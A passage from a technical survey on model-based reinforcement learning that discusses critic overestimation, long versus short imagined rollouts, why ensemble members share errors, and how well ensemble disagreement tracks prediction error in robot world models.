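The critics give similar values at states where the data keep correcting them, but their values differ more at the edge of the rollouts' reach. Training uses the lowest value as the target, which biases the target downward, the reverse of the optimizer's curse. If the errors of ten critics are independent and normally distributed, this lowers the target by about 1.5 points on average when their standard deviation is 1 point, and by about 31 points when it is 20. An extra term in the training objective keeps the critics from becoming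 too alike.

RAVL still uses rollouts of only one or five steps. With the true dynamics, it scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets in the table, and with learned models it roughly matched MOBILE. It does not protect against model error itself. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks and that other tasks may also need protection against model error. In their tests with camera images, they kept a disagreement penalty because it improved performance. RAVL's lowest estimate can also be too high, for example if all ten critics overrate a state by 30 points.

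The same remedy later proved useful outside offline learning. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) studied agents that choose each action by searching the world model for a good action sequence. They give two reasons why search may not improve on the policy network even when the model is accurate.

One has nothing to do with overestimation. Imagine a chain of positions with a reward at the far end, where one of ten actions moves the agent forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. The agent has a perfect model and a perfect critic, and tries $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions. With $A$ actions to choose from, the probability that at least one sequence avoids the dead end is

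$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\Big)^m$$

With ten actions and 1,000 sequences, this probability is 0.63 for a three-step search and about $10^{-7}$ for a ten-step search. An agent that just took the action with the highest value would go straight to the reward. Practical planners sample better by drawing some candidates from the policy network, but the number of possible sequences still grows exponentially with the length of the search. This is a reason to keep search short even when the model is perfect.

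The other reason concerns the critic. Chang and colleagues compared two similar agents, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. TD-MPC2 normally searches three steps ahead, while MR.Q normally does not search and learns a model only to obtain useful features. They ran each agent with and without the same search procedure on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks. The two agents had similar errors in their predicted states and in the value estimates that guided the search, but search improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all tasks and consistently made MR.Q worse. On one task, where a two-link arm has to swing upright, search lowered MR.Q's score by 107 points on a 1,000-point scale.

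Chang and colleagues trace the damage to a mismatch in how the critic learns. Search is too slow to run inside every training update, so the critic's targets use the action that the policy network would take in the next state, while the actions in the real data were selected by the search. If the two differ, the critic bootstraps from the values of actions that rarely appear in the data, and errors in those values go uncorrected. This has the same structure as the edge-of-reach problem, with actions in place of states. Because the search looks for the highest value, it then finds many overestimates.

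Their agent, MRS.Q, takes the minimum value estimate from an ensemble of critics. This change made search useful, and the agent outperformed leading model-based and model-free agents across more than 50 tasks with a single set of hyperparameters. MR.Q already used the lower of two critics' estimates in its targets, but that was evidently not enough once search was used to collect data. The paper concludes that reducing overestimation matters more for search than making the model or the critic more accurate. This conclusion applies to horizons of about three steps, over which model errors have little time to accumulate.

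### The case for long rollouts

An alternative to repairing the critic is to rely on it less. Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, when theorists mostly warned against it. Their task was cart-pole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. They fitted small networks to 20,000 transitions from a random policy, under which the pole fell after 22 steps on average.

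In open-loop rollouts, even the best model diverged from the true trajectory long before it reached hundreds of steps. In closed-loop rollouts, every model stayed close to the real trajectory except one trained for a single epoch. A model trained for ten epochs had a much larger one-step error than the best model, but its closed-loop rollouts were almost as good. A balancing policy corrects any lean it observes, both in the model and in reality, which brings the Lipschitz constant of the whole step, policy and dynamics together, below 1.

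The team then estimated values from 1,000-step rollouts without a critic. The root-mean-square error was 3.9 points on a scale where perfect balance is worth 100. A critic that learned by bootstrapping from the recorded transitions had an error of 26.1 points. An identical network trained on the rollout estimates had an error of 6.4 points, so the network's size did not cause the critic's larger error.

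More accurate values also led to better policies. Wissmann and colleagues replaced the bootstrapped targets in a standard offline algorithm with returns from long rollouts. The share of training iterations that yielded a policy that balanced the pole for 5,000 steps in every test episode rose from 3.8% to 23.3%.

Cart-pole is a favourable case because it has four state variables and the goal is to stay in one place. The measured errors are also unsigned, so they do not show how much of the critic's error was overestimation. The critic in the comparison used no model, so the result does not show how short model rollouts would have done.

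Ni and colleagues tested the idea on harder tasks and measured overestimation directly. They wanted to avoid penalties on uncertainty, because a strong penalty can keep an agent from ever finding a better option. They illustrate this with two slot machines and a dataset in which a player used only the first. An agent with a strong penalty stays with that machine even when the other pays more. Their own agent tries the second machine briefly and then commits to the better one.

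The resulting algorithm, NEUBAY, treats an ensemble of 100 world models as a sample of possible environments. Each rollout uses one member throughout, and the policy has a memory, so it can learn from experience which kind of environment it is in. Without a penalty, the critic can overestimate values. Long rollouts are meant to counter this by reducing the weight $\gamma^H$ of the critic's estimate at the end of the rollout.

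Ni and colleagues support the argument with a bound. If the critic's error at the end of the rollout is $\epsilon$ and the update $j$ steps into the rollout has an error of at most $\delta_j$, then

$$|Q - Q^\pi| \;\le\; \sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\delta_j + \gamma^H\epsilon$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the policy's value inside the world model, so the bound doesn't cover the model's own errors, which a longer rollout can make worse. The bound also limits only the size of the error. The claim that $\epsilon$ is usually an overestimate rests on a separate argument, that the policy tends to pick actions whose values are too high.

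NEUBAY has two safeguards against model error. The first, *layer normalisation*, rescales the network's internal features to a fixed length, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the predicted states diverged within about ten steps without layer normalisation but stayed bounded with it. The second is a flexible horizon. The agent computes the ensemble's disagreement for every state and action in the dataset and uses the $\zeta$ quantile as its threshold. A rollout continues until the disagreement exceeds the threshold, the task ends, or the episode reaches its maximum length. At $\zeta = 1$, the threshold is the highest disagreement in the dataset. At $\zeta = 0.9$, one recorded step in ten would exceed it, so even a rollout through familiar states would stop after about ten steps.

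With $\zeta = 1$, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task, and the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000 steps. These ranges cover 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes. The next table gives average scores as the threshold falls and rollouts become shorter. NeoRL is a set of simulated robots with less varied data, Adroit has a robotic hand handle objects, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. The last two averages leave out tasks on which the agent scored zero.

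| Threshold $\zeta$ | D4RL walking and running | NeoRL | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

At $\zeta = 0.9$ the score was 5 or less on 16 datasets. In these failures the critic's values on the recorded data were far above the returns the policy obtained. Shorter rollouts thus increased overestimation and worsened real performance. The drop may be somewhat exaggerated, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings with $\zeta = 1$ and kept them fixed when they lowered $\zeta$.

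Long rollouts did not make NEUBAY the best method overall. It averaged 80.1 on the D4RL walking and running tasks, against 83.6 for the best rival, and 64.7 on NeoRL, against 73.3. On the full Adroit set, it scored 21.1 against 28.1 for the best model-based rival, and on the full AntMaze set, it scored 28.8 against 64.9. NEUBAY had the highest mean on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. Like its rivals, it had two settings tuned for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which an agent restricted to offline data could not do.

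The two approaches can also work together. Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY hardly changed the D4RL average, but on one Hopper dataset a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues also discuss ADM-v2, which combines a penalty with full-episode rollouts of up to 1,000 steps. Its rollouts helped most under a strong penalty, and very long ones could make performance worse when the penalty was light. So reducing the critic's weight doesn't help once the model's errors become the larger problem.

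### Two rollout lengths in one agent

An imagined rollout determines which states the agent trains on and supplies the value estimates for them. In *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Kubo, Parmas and Ishii (2025) argue that these two functions need different rollout lengths.

Their agent learns online, so its replay buffer contains states that older, worse policies visited. A *distribution rollout* of 20 steps starts from those states and follows the current policy, which brings the training states closer to the ones this policy would visit. The agent then runs a *training rollout* of 5 steps from each sampled state and computes the H-step estimate. Model error limits the length of the distribution rollout. The training rollout is limited instead by the size of its gradients, because the actor learns by differentiating the estimate through the whole chain of predictions, and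 these gradients can become enormous in a long chain. A longer training rollout might well give a less biased value and still make learning unstable.

Kubo and colleagues tested the agent without its distribution rollout and then without its training rollout on ten control tasks, with eight training runs per setting. The full agent outperformed both reduced versions. The version without training rollouts, which bootstraps after every step, was clearly worse on all ten tasks. Among the lengths they tried, 20 steps worked well for the distribution rollout, and 5 gave a good balance for the training rollout.

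They also froze the model and the actor after 100,000 steps in each of five environments and trained new critics with and without distribution rollouts. They then compared the resulting 5-step estimates with real returns for 256 recorded states and actions. The estimates were clearly more accurate with distribution rollouts in three of the environments, especially early in training. Both versions had the same 5-step horizon, so the difference came from where the critic was trained.

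This fits the edge-of-reach account. Without the distribution rollout, the critic trains only on recorded states and bootstraps from states five steps beyond them. With it, the critic also trains on states up to about 20 steps away, although it still bootstraps from some a few steps further out. The edge moves outwards but does not disappear, and an online agent can eventually visit it and collect real data there. The result is more convincing because the ten tasks came from both OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) reports that agents trained on model-generated transitions can do well on Gym tasks and much worse on the Control Suite.

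### When a longer rollout lowers the bias

The equation at the start of this section gives a simple rule. Suppose the model overstates each reward by $m$, and the critic overstates the value of the final state by $c$ wherever the rollout ends. The bias of the estimate is then

$$\frac{m}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^H\Big(c - \frac{m}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

As the horizon grows, the bias moves from the critic's overestimate $c$ towards $m/(1-\gamma)$, where $m$ is the amount by which the model overstates each reward. A longer rollout lowers the bias if $m < (1-\gamma)\,c$ and raises it if $m > (1-\gamma)\,c$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a critic that is 30 points too high, a longer rollout lowers the bias only if the model overstates each reward by less than 0.3.

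If the model's errors compound, $m$ is no longer constant, and an intermediate rollout length can be best. The last column of the table assumes that the overstatement starts at zero and grows by 0.01 per step.

| Horizon | Bias if $m = 0.1$ | Bias if $m = 0.5$ | Bias if $m$ grows by 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 28.6 |
| 15 | 27.2 | 32.8 | 26.8 |
| 30 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
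| 50 | 22.1 | 37.9 | 27.0 |
| 100 | 17.3 | 42.7 | 37.1 |

In the growing case the bias is lowest at about 30 steps, where the model's overstatement reaches 0.3. This rollout length is longer if the policy corrects its own deviations, as in cart-pole, because $m$ stays small for longer, and shorter if the policy has found a flaw in the model, which raises $m$. The critic's error also depends on where the rollout ends. It is likely to be large at the edge of reach or in an invented state, and smaller among states that the agent visits often. This helps explain why Dreamer 3, which keeps collecting real experience, works with rollouts of about 15 steps, while NEUBAY failed on many datasets when its rollouts were short.

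The sign of $c$ also matters. Taking the minimum over several critics can push the final estimate below the true value. A longer rollout then usually raises the estimate, which at first brings it closer to the true value but can later make it too high if the model is too optimistic.

Measuring $m$ and $c$ requires real returns. Kubo and colleagues could obtain them, and propose using a small number of real samples to choose the length of the training rollout. An offline agent has no such samples. NEUBAY uses ensemble disagreement to decide when to stop a rollout, so a rollout can continue for hundreds of steps through states where all 100 models make the same mistake.

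## Why can all members of an ensemble be wrong in the same direction?

The members of an ensemble usually share their recordings, architecture and training objective. An error that comes from one of these can appear in every member, and averaging doesn't remove it.

### The algebra of a shared error

Take a single predicted quantity, such as the reward for the robot's next step, and write the prediction of member $i$ as

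$$f_i = y + b + e_i$$

Here $y$ is the true value, $b$ is the error common to all members, and $e_i$ is the member's own error, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Averaging $K$ members leaves $b$ as it is and shrinks the individual errors. If those are independent, the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - y)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{K}$$

Disagreement depends on the distance between each member and the mean. That distance is $f_i - \bar f = e_i - \bar e$, because $y$ and $b$ both cancel. Its expected square is

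$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (f_i-\bar f)^2\Big] = s^2$$

which does not contain $b$. (Dividing by $K$ instead of $K-1$ only multiplies the result by $(K-1)/K$.)

Suppose every member overstates the reward by a shared error of $b = 0.5$, and the individual errors have a standard deviation of $s = 0.1$. With five members, the typical error of the mean is $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.002}$, or about 0.50, while the spread is about 0.10. With fifty members, both values are about the same. Without the shared error, increasing the ensemble from five to fifty members would have cut the typical error from 0.045 to 0.014.

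A better measure of disagreement would not reveal the shared error $b$. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for ensembles of language models that grade text, but the argument applies to any ensemble. If the true value were higher by some amount and every member's error were lower by the same amount, all the predictions would stay the same. So no calculation on the predictions alone can recover $b$ without an outside measurement or an extra assumption.

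### When the individual errors are correlated

The individual errors may also be correlated. *DICE* (2021) gives the general formula, which Ueda and Nakano published in 1996: the expected squared error of the mean is the squared bias, plus the average variance divided by $K$, plus $(1 - 1/K)$ times the average covariance between members. If every pair of members has correlation $\rho$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar f) = s^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{squared disagreement}] = s^2(1-\rho)$$

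The variance of the ensemble's mean never falls below $\rho s^2$, however large the ensemble. Correlation also reduces disagreement among the members, so the ensemble looks more reliable even as its mean becomes less reliable. The table uses $b = 0$ and $s = 0.1$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Typical error, 5 members | Typical error, 50 members | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.100 |
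| 0.5 | 0.077 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 0.9 | 0.096 | 0.095 | 0.032 |

Afrin and Shihab express the loss from correlated errors as an effective ensemble size, $K/(1 + (K-1)\rho)$, where $K$ is the number of members and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. At $\rho = 0.5$, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and fifty are equivalent to 1.96.

Shared errors limit how far an ensemble can reduce the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example of ten equally good policies, a single model overestimated the winner by about 15 points. Averaging fifty models with independent errors lowers the overestimate to about 2 points, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about 11.

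Even separately built models can have strongly correlated errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines an ensemble of 28 models that forecast infectious disease. Compared with repeating the latest observation, the ensemble reduced the mean absolute error by 34%, and the best single model reduced it by 33%. The paper calculates that unbiased models with independent errors would have reduced it by 97%. That seems too high, because averaging 28 independent errors divides their variance by 28 but the typical error only by $\sqrt{28}$, or about 5.3. Averaging 28 independent models as good as the best one would therefore have reduced the error by about 87%, which is still far more than 34%.

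Whether an error counts as correlation or as $b$ depends on what one treats as random. If the robot by chance fell less often than usual during data collection, every member will underestimate the risk of falling. This error would vary if the data collection were repeated many times, so across those repetitions it appears as correlation. For engineers who have only one dataset, the error is fixed, so it acts exactly like $b$.

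### Where shared errors come from

Gaps in the data are the most obvious cause of shared errors. Suppose the recordings show the robot walking uphill without a load and on level ground with one, but never uphill with a load. It normally walks at 1.0 metres per second, the slope slows it by 0.2 and the load by 0.1. Networks that add the two effects will all predict 0.7 for the combination, though the real robot might tip over backwards.

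*Stable but Hidden* (Sevi and Laulainen, 2026) analyses gaps of this kind. A term such as $\lambda \times \text{slope} \times \text{load}$ is zero in every recorded case, so every value of $\lambda$ fits the recordings equally well. If $\lambda$ can lie anywhere between $-\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$, no method can guarantee an expected squared error below $\Lambda^2$ times the average of $(\text{slope} \times \text{load})^2$, and more data of the same kind doesn't lower this bound. Ensemble members that all extrapolate in the same way don't disagree at all.

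The experiments tested predictions for materials combining two chemical elements that appeared separately in the training data but never together. Some pairs were consistently harder to predict than others across learning methods, but ensemble disagreement did not reliably identify the harder pairs.

An unmeasured variable can mislead every member of an ensemble, even when the data seem complete. Suppose drivers take a bend fast when the road is dry and slowly when it is icy, and the log contains their speed but not the ice. They never skid on the dry road and skid 10% of the time on ice. A model trained on this log learns that fast driving never leads to a skid and that slow driving does 10% of the time. But suppose the road is icy on half of all days, and fast driving on ice leads to a skid 60% of the time. Then a policy that always drives fast will skid 30% of the time, while one that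 always drives slowly will skid 5% of the time. All members therefore rank the two policies in the wrong order, and a longer log only makes them more confident in that ranking.

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, show that hypothetical worlds with different hidden variables can produce the same recorded data but have different best actions. They call the resulting uncertainty *delphic*. It remains even with unlimited data and a deterministic environment. To estimate it, they train models with different assumptions about the hidden variable and compare the values these models give to the same policy. The members of an ordinary ensemble all make the same assumption, usually that there is no hidden variable.

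*The same architecture and regularisation* lead all members towards the same kind of function. Neural networks tend to fit the smoothest curve through their data, and common regularisers strengthen this tendency. But when a robot's foot hits a hard floor, its velocity drops to zero almost instantly, and the members all smooth out this sudden change.

Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, measured the effect with a simulated weight that falls from one metre onto springy ground. Networks predicted the weight's velocity after one second from its starting velocity. For each of two ground stiffnesses, they trained 100 networks, each on its own small sample of data. On the stiffer ground, the mean squared error was 413% higher and the variance between networks 309% higher. Disagreement between the networks was therefore some warning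 of the error, but it grew more slowly. Since a network's expected squared error is $b^2 + s^2$, the shared part, $b^2$, must have grown by more than 413%.

In a second experiment, networks learned how a cube tumbles across the floor, and more data helped surprisingly little when contacts were hard. Going from 50 to 5,000 recorded throws cut the gap between test and training error more than a hundredfold for the softer contacts, but less than tenfold for the hardest. Even the hardest setting let the 10 cm cube sink 12 mm into the ground, so real floors are harder still. *ContactNets* (2020) reports that stopping training early doesn't solve the problem either, because it produces a smooth curve that misses important features of the impact.

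Ensemble members trained with the same loss have the same target. A network trained on squared error learns to predict the average outcome. Suppose the robot's foot catches on a step. Half the time the robot recovers and its torso is at 1.0 metre, and half the time it falls and its torso ends up at 0.2 metres. Every member predicts 0.6 metres, a height that never occurs. If the robot counts as upright above 0.5 metres, they all predict a reward of 1, although the true average reward is 0.5.

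Many ensembles let each network predict a variance $\sigma^2$ along with its mean $\mu$, and minimise

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (Bahl, Elmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness of this loss. The correction to the mean is proportional to $(y-\mu)/\sigma^2$, so for the same error it is a hundred times smaller at $\sigma = 1$ than at $\sigma = 0.1$. Where the prediction is poor, training may raise the variance instead of improving the mean, and this can happen to every member at the same hard inputs.

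*A shared encoder or network trunk* can remove the relevant information before it reaches the ensemble members. To save computation, designers often train one large network and attach several small output heads as the members. If the trunk gives a wet floor and a dry floor the same features, each head must predict the same grip on both, however different its weights are. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, warn of this problem in a method that judges uncertainty by distance from the training data in feature space. If the network maps an unfamiliar input onto familiar features, the method does not flag it. Disagreement between heads can still be useful, since *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that it tracked which rollouts went wrong in a robot model. Latent world models have a similar weakness because their ensembles often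 measure disagreement in the latent space, as *Biased Dreams* (2026) notes.

### What resampling and new starting weights can expose

Neither new starting weights nor resampled data can expose every source of shared error.

| Source of the shared error | New starting weights | Resampled data |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the data | Sometimes, if members extrapolate differently | Rarely, since a resample contains no new situations |
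| Unmeasured variable | No | No |
| Architecture and regularisation | Only if training ends in different solutions | Shows sensitivity to the sample, but not the smoothing |
| Loss | No | No |
| Shared encoder or trunk | Only if each member gets its own trunk | Only if each member gets its own trunk |

Resampling also has a drawback, because a resample of the usual kind contains only about 63% of the distinct data points. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) noted this and found that random starting weights and shuffled data were enough for good results. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) compared ensembles with and without resampling on eight datasets, and the resampled ensemble had larger errors on all of them, by about 3% to more than 30%. Designers therefore have good reason to train every member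 on the full data, though this removes one source of variety.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that current methods for estimating *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that more data or a better model could reduce, are fundamentally incomplete. They illustrate this with a simple curve,

$$y = \sin\Big(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\Big) + \text{noise}$$

The curve swings rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. A deep ensemble, whose members differed only in their random seeds, missed much of the pattern on the left, but disagreement there was low because the members made similar mistakes. The networks also predicted far too much noise on the left. Training fits the predicted variance to the remaining error, which includes $b^2$, so the shared error appears as noise in the data. An agent that checks only disagreement will miss this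 error, and one that checks the predicted noise can't distinguish it from real randomness.

With 100 training points, the ensemble's average bias was 0.147 and its variance was 0.007, or a standard deviation of about 0.08. The paper lists the bias next to the variance, which makes the gap between them look larger than it is in the same units. With 500 points, the bias was 0.100 and the standard deviation was about 0.06. An ensemble trained on resampled data did little better at 100 points, with a bias of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.08.

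Jiménez and colleagues also generated 20 completely new datasets and trained ten networks on each. The variance across these 200 networks was 0.041, about six times that of the deep ensemble, so the ensemble underestimated even the part of the uncertainty that comes from variance. The comparison isn't exact because the 200 networks probably trained for longer. They were still biased, by 0.084 on average.

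A large enough network can approximate almost any curve. The paper attributes the bias instead to limited data and to the regularisation needed to learn from them. It recommends that users in safety-critical settings treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and assess bias separately.

### Pushing the members apart

A *repulsive ensemble* trains its members to differ by adding a term to the loss that penalises similar predictions. Bahl and colleagues tested such ensembles in particle physics, where networks can replace slow calculations of an *amplitude*, a quantity that determines how likely a collision is to produce a certain outcome. They used 1.1 million calculated examples of collisions between two gluons that produce two photons and a gluon. The examples had no added noise, so any remaining error came from the networks.

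Ensembles of small networks, each with one hidden layer of 32 units, overestimated the amplitude in about 55% of cases. They overestimated the largest amplitudes, for which there were few examples, by up to a factor of about 100. The individual members had the same bias as their mean. Changing the strength of the repulsion had little effect on the bias, and training ten times longer didn't remove it. A larger network, with three layers of 128 units, reduced the bias at large amplitudes by up to two orders of magnitude. The bias therefore arose mainly because the small networks were not flexible enough.

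The paper gives the same error figures, to two decimal places, for a single member and for the ensemble mean, which is probably a mistake in the table. But its plots of the individual members show the same pattern. As the team increased the ensemble to 128 members, the error first fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ and then levelled off at a relative error of about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, much as the formula $b^2 + s^2/K$ predicts.

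This was a weak test of repulsion, because the weight of the repulsive term shrinks as the dataset grows. Once the networks trained on more than a tenth of the examples, the strength of repulsion no longer affected even the estimated uncertainty. Stronger repulsion would presumably increase the disagreement, but the repulsive term depends only on the members' predictions, not the true value, so nothing in it directs their mean towards the truth.

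### When disagreement is informative

Disagreement is still useful when $b$ is small and the individual errors are mostly independent. The expected squared error of the mean is then $s^2/K$, and the squared disagreement is $s^2$. These rise and fall together from one input to the next, so the predictions with the most disagreement are the least reliable.

Random starting weights often give an ensemble enough variety. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) notes that networks with similar weights should make correlated predictions, which is a reason to start each member afresh instead of slightly altering one trained network. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the effects of random seeds and resampled data on several classification tasks. Seeds accounted for most of the epistemic uncertainty, and ordinary deep ensembles captured this part well. However, their theory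 assumes that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true probabilities exactly, which excludes errors caused by an unsuitable architecture. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty also leaves out bias from other sources.

Disagreement also flags many inputs far from the data. Bahl and colleagues left part of the range out of their training examples, and the ensemble's uncertainty revealed the gap. Tangsali and colleagues tested ensembles and two other methods on simulated airflow around cars, and all three generally gave higher uncertainty where the errors were larger. Disagreement isn't always reliable away from familiar behaviour, though. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that, in one family of these models, disagreement ranked errors well near the task policy's data but gave inconclusive results under random actions.

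These findings are compatible with a large shared error, because far from the data the disagreement $s$ often grows along with the shared error $b$. If $b = 5$ and $s = 3$, the disagreement understates the error but is still large enough to serve as a clear warning. The dangerous inputs have a large $b$ and a small $s$.

A policy that trains against a disagreement penalty may learn to favor inputs where the members agree on a reward that is too high. Suppose walking earns a reward of 1 per step, and the members agree on this. For a deep crouch, they predict 3 on average, with a disagreement of 2.5. For a kneeling posture, they predict 2 on average, with a disagreement of 0.1. The real reward for both postures is 0. If the agent subtracts the disagreement from the predicted reward, the crouch scores 0.5, walking scores 1 and kneeling scores 1.9. The penalty steers the policy away from the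 crouch, where the model's error is largest, but the policy still learns to kneel.

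## Does disagreement track error in models of physical state?

How often a disagreement penalty fails the way it did with the kneeling robot depends on how closely disagreement tracks error in trained models. This is easiest to check in state-based models, because researchers can compare each predicted joint angle directly with the actual angle in the robot or its simulator.

### Ranking errors and sizing them

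An uncertainty estimate can rank predictions by reliability and indicate how large their errors are likely to be.

| Prediction | Disagreement (degrees) | Actual error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 |
| C | 0.3 | 2 |
| D | 0.5 | 8 |
| E | 1.0 | 15 |

*Spearman's rank correlation* measures how well the two orders match. Number the $n$ predictions from smallest to largest in each column, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of prediction $i$. If there are no ties,

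$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Here only B and C have swapped places, so it is 0.9.

*Coverage* is the share of predictions whose error is no larger than the stated uncertainty. If errors are normally distributed and the stated uncertainty is correct, one standard deviation covers 68% of them and two cover 95%. In the table, coverage is zero because every error is at least six times the disagreement. Multiplying each disagreement by 15 would raise coverage to 80% and leave the rank correlation at 0.9. The rank correlation can therefore be very high even when the uncertainty estimate is far too small.

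### Evidence that disagreement helps

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several uncertainty measures on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In one test, they trained ensembles on one dataset and measured the ensembles' errors on data that other policies had collected from the same robot.

Another test reproduced model exploitation. The team trained policies inside the model without a penalty, then used the five whose returns the model overestimated most to generate trajectories in the model. They loaded each imagined state and action into the true simulator and compared the simulator's next state with the model's prediction. The table shows the rank correlation between this one-step error and the ensemble's standard deviation, which combines the members' disagreement with the noise each member predicts.

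| Test data | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of other policies | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Trajectories of policies that exploit the model | 0.61 | 0.79 |

On Hopper, the ranking was as good under exploitation as on recorded data. On HalfCheetah, it was noticeably worse under exploitation, which is the case that matters most for a penalty. The choice of measure also matters, since two other measures from earlier work had correlations between −0.02 and 0.50. Lu and colleagues found that the successful measures tracked the model's error more closely than they tracked distance from the data, so a state with a low value may still be far from the data.

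Penalties based on such measures can improve policies. *MOPO* (2020), one of the penalised offline methods, did significantly better with a penalty than without one, whether the penalty was based on ensemble disagreement or on the noise that the models predict.

An agent can also use uncertainty to decide when to end a rollout. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) set rollout length with an uncertainty threshold that adjusts during training. On a simulated humanoid, learning became unstable when they fixed the threshold at either of two values, which they attribute to model exploitation. A threshold depends on the size of the uncertainty estimate, and the right threshold evidently changes as the model and policy change.

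Replacing the threshold with a rule based on rank also made performance much worse, possibly because a ranking identifies the most reliable predictions in a batch but doesn't show when all of them are bad. These experiments measured how well the agent learned, so they are only indirect evidence about how closely uncertainty tracks error.

### Disagreement on a real robot

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, used a disagreement penalty to train policies for real robots from recorded data alone. Their model, RWM-U, extends their earlier Robotic World Model (RWM), a recurrent network that reads the last 32 states and actions and learns to predict eight steps ahead from its own predictions. RWM-U has five output heads, each of which predicts the next state. The policy trains in rollouts of 100 steps (two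 seconds of motion), and at each step the algorithm subtracts the heads' disagreement, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the reward.

The next table gives normalised scores on ANYmal D, a real four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed.

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
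| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The best mixture beat both the policy that had collected the data, which scored 0.79, and one trained in a carefully tuned physics simulator, which scored 0.88. Li and colleagues attribute the drop with more real data to the lack of variety in real recordings, which contain few risky movements or failures.

The robot's behavior depended heavily on the penalty weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the policy earned high imagined rewards, but the real robot walked unsteadily and often collided with things. With $\lambda = 1.0$ it walked well, and with $\lambda = 2.0$ it stood still or barely moved. Choosing between these weights required tests outside the world model.

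Li and colleagues claim that disagreement "closely follows the trend of the prediction error" and that the model propagates uncertainty effectively over long horizons. The robot's performance supports these claims only indirectly, because a hand-tuned penalty can help even if the disagreement has the wrong size.

### Good ranking and poor coverage

Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, tested both claims in the preprint *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*. Li and colleagues had released their code, one trained model, and a recording of ten 20-second episodes in which the ANYmal D robot trots on flat ground in a physics simulator. Before training new versions, Singh rebuilt the model and confirmed that its outputs and gradients exactly matched those of the released code.

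Each episode provides two separate test trajectories, for a total of only 20. The model receives 32 recorded steps and then predicts the next 368 from the recorded actions, so these are open-loop rollouts. The release does not record which data trained the model, so the tests of the released model may include its own training data.

Over the first 100 predicted steps, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90. Some of that correlation is expected, because error grows along a rollout, so even a step counter would correlate with it. But disagreement ranked the errors better than a step counter at every horizon of eight steps or more. In a broader audit of the same system, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), the correlation was still 0.42 when the rollout and the step number were held fixed.

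The ensemble was much worse at estimating the size of its errors. The figures in the table cover all predictions up to the given step.

| Steps predicted | Errors within one standard deviation (target 68%) | Factor by which the disagreement is too small |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6.6 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 31 |
| 368 | 3.6% | 42 |

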